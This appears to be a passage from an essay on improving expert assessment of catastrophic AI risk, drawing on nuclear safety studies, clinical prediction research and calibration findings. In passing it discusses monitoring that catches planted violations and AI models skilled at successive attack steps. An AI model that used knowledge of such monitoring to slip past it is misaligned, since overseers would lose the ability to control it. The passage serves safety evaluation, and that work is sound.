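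The same weakness affected the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear reactor accident into small events and combined their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues take the study as an inspiration for modeling AI risk. Official reviewers three years later praised its advances but were "certain" that its error bands were too narrow, partly because of poor data and statistics. Also in 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together, and breaking a problem into parts does not reveal that the parts can fail together in this way.

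Assessors can also write down how they will combine the ratings before they see them. There is strong evidence that consistency helps. Random weights, applied consistently, predicted managers' performance better than the psychologists who had rated them. There is only indirect evidence that announcing a rule in advance makes safety assessments more accurate, but doing so would prevent some obvious abuses. For example, Anthropic could not have followed up only the survey answers that implied more danger if it had fixed a rule beforehand.

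A rule that adds up cues lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another, which is reasonable for grades and test scores but not for two safeguards that must both work. For safeguards, the assessor could instead require every item to pass, as the PERC checklist does for pulmonary embolism. Such a rule misses few dangers but raises many false alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a delay would be. The rule should also be short. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five quantities has ten correlations between pairs, while one with ten has 45. Nobody has the data to estimate these correlations, so most current models assume they are zero, even though an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

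A fixed rule will sometimes give an answer that looks plainly wrong, and people may then abandon it. Dawes saw a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stop using Goldberg's rule for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no judge who did better. Assessors can prepare by listing in advance the few verifiable facts that would justify setting the rule aside, and by recording every exception.

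Predictions that can soon be checked are the closest substitute for a track record. Dawes advised clinicians to write down their predictions before the outcome, so that they would remember their failures as well as their successes. Assessors could predict the next model's test scores, the share of planted violations that monitoring will catch, or the result of an experiment with novice hackers. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set ranges that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, 20 to 50 percent of true values fall outside. An assessor this overconfident would miss about four to ten times in 20 predictions, whereas a well-calibrated one would miss four or more times in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 20. Twenty predictions would therefore be enough to reveal severe overconfidence, but far too few to verify a claim of 99.9 percent.

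Feedback can also improve predictions, as it did when Lin and colleagues' volunteers predicted violent arrests. The volunteers mainly learned how rare such arrests were. AI assessors cannot learn the rate of catastrophes this way, but they could learn how often their assumptions fail. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumption behind each number in a risk model and the evidence for it, then reviewing the model when new evidence overturns an assumption. A new attack method or a much more capable AI model would prompt a review at once, instead of at the next scheduled date.

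Finally, assessors can decline to give a judgment. There is little evidence on how well experts choose when to do so. Clinicians' confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy, which suggests that a feeling of doubt is a poor guide. It would be safer to decide based on external facts, such as whether the assessor has made similar predictions before and learned how they turned out. An assessor who has never had such feedback could still report the ratings and explain what they leave out, without turning them into a probability.

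If the assessor declines to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, someone will still decide whether to release the system, so declining is not neutral. It favors release if the assessor's silence counts as approval. A safety case avoids this problem when the developer has to show that the system is safe for its stated use. The assessor can then report that the developer has not done so, without estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe.
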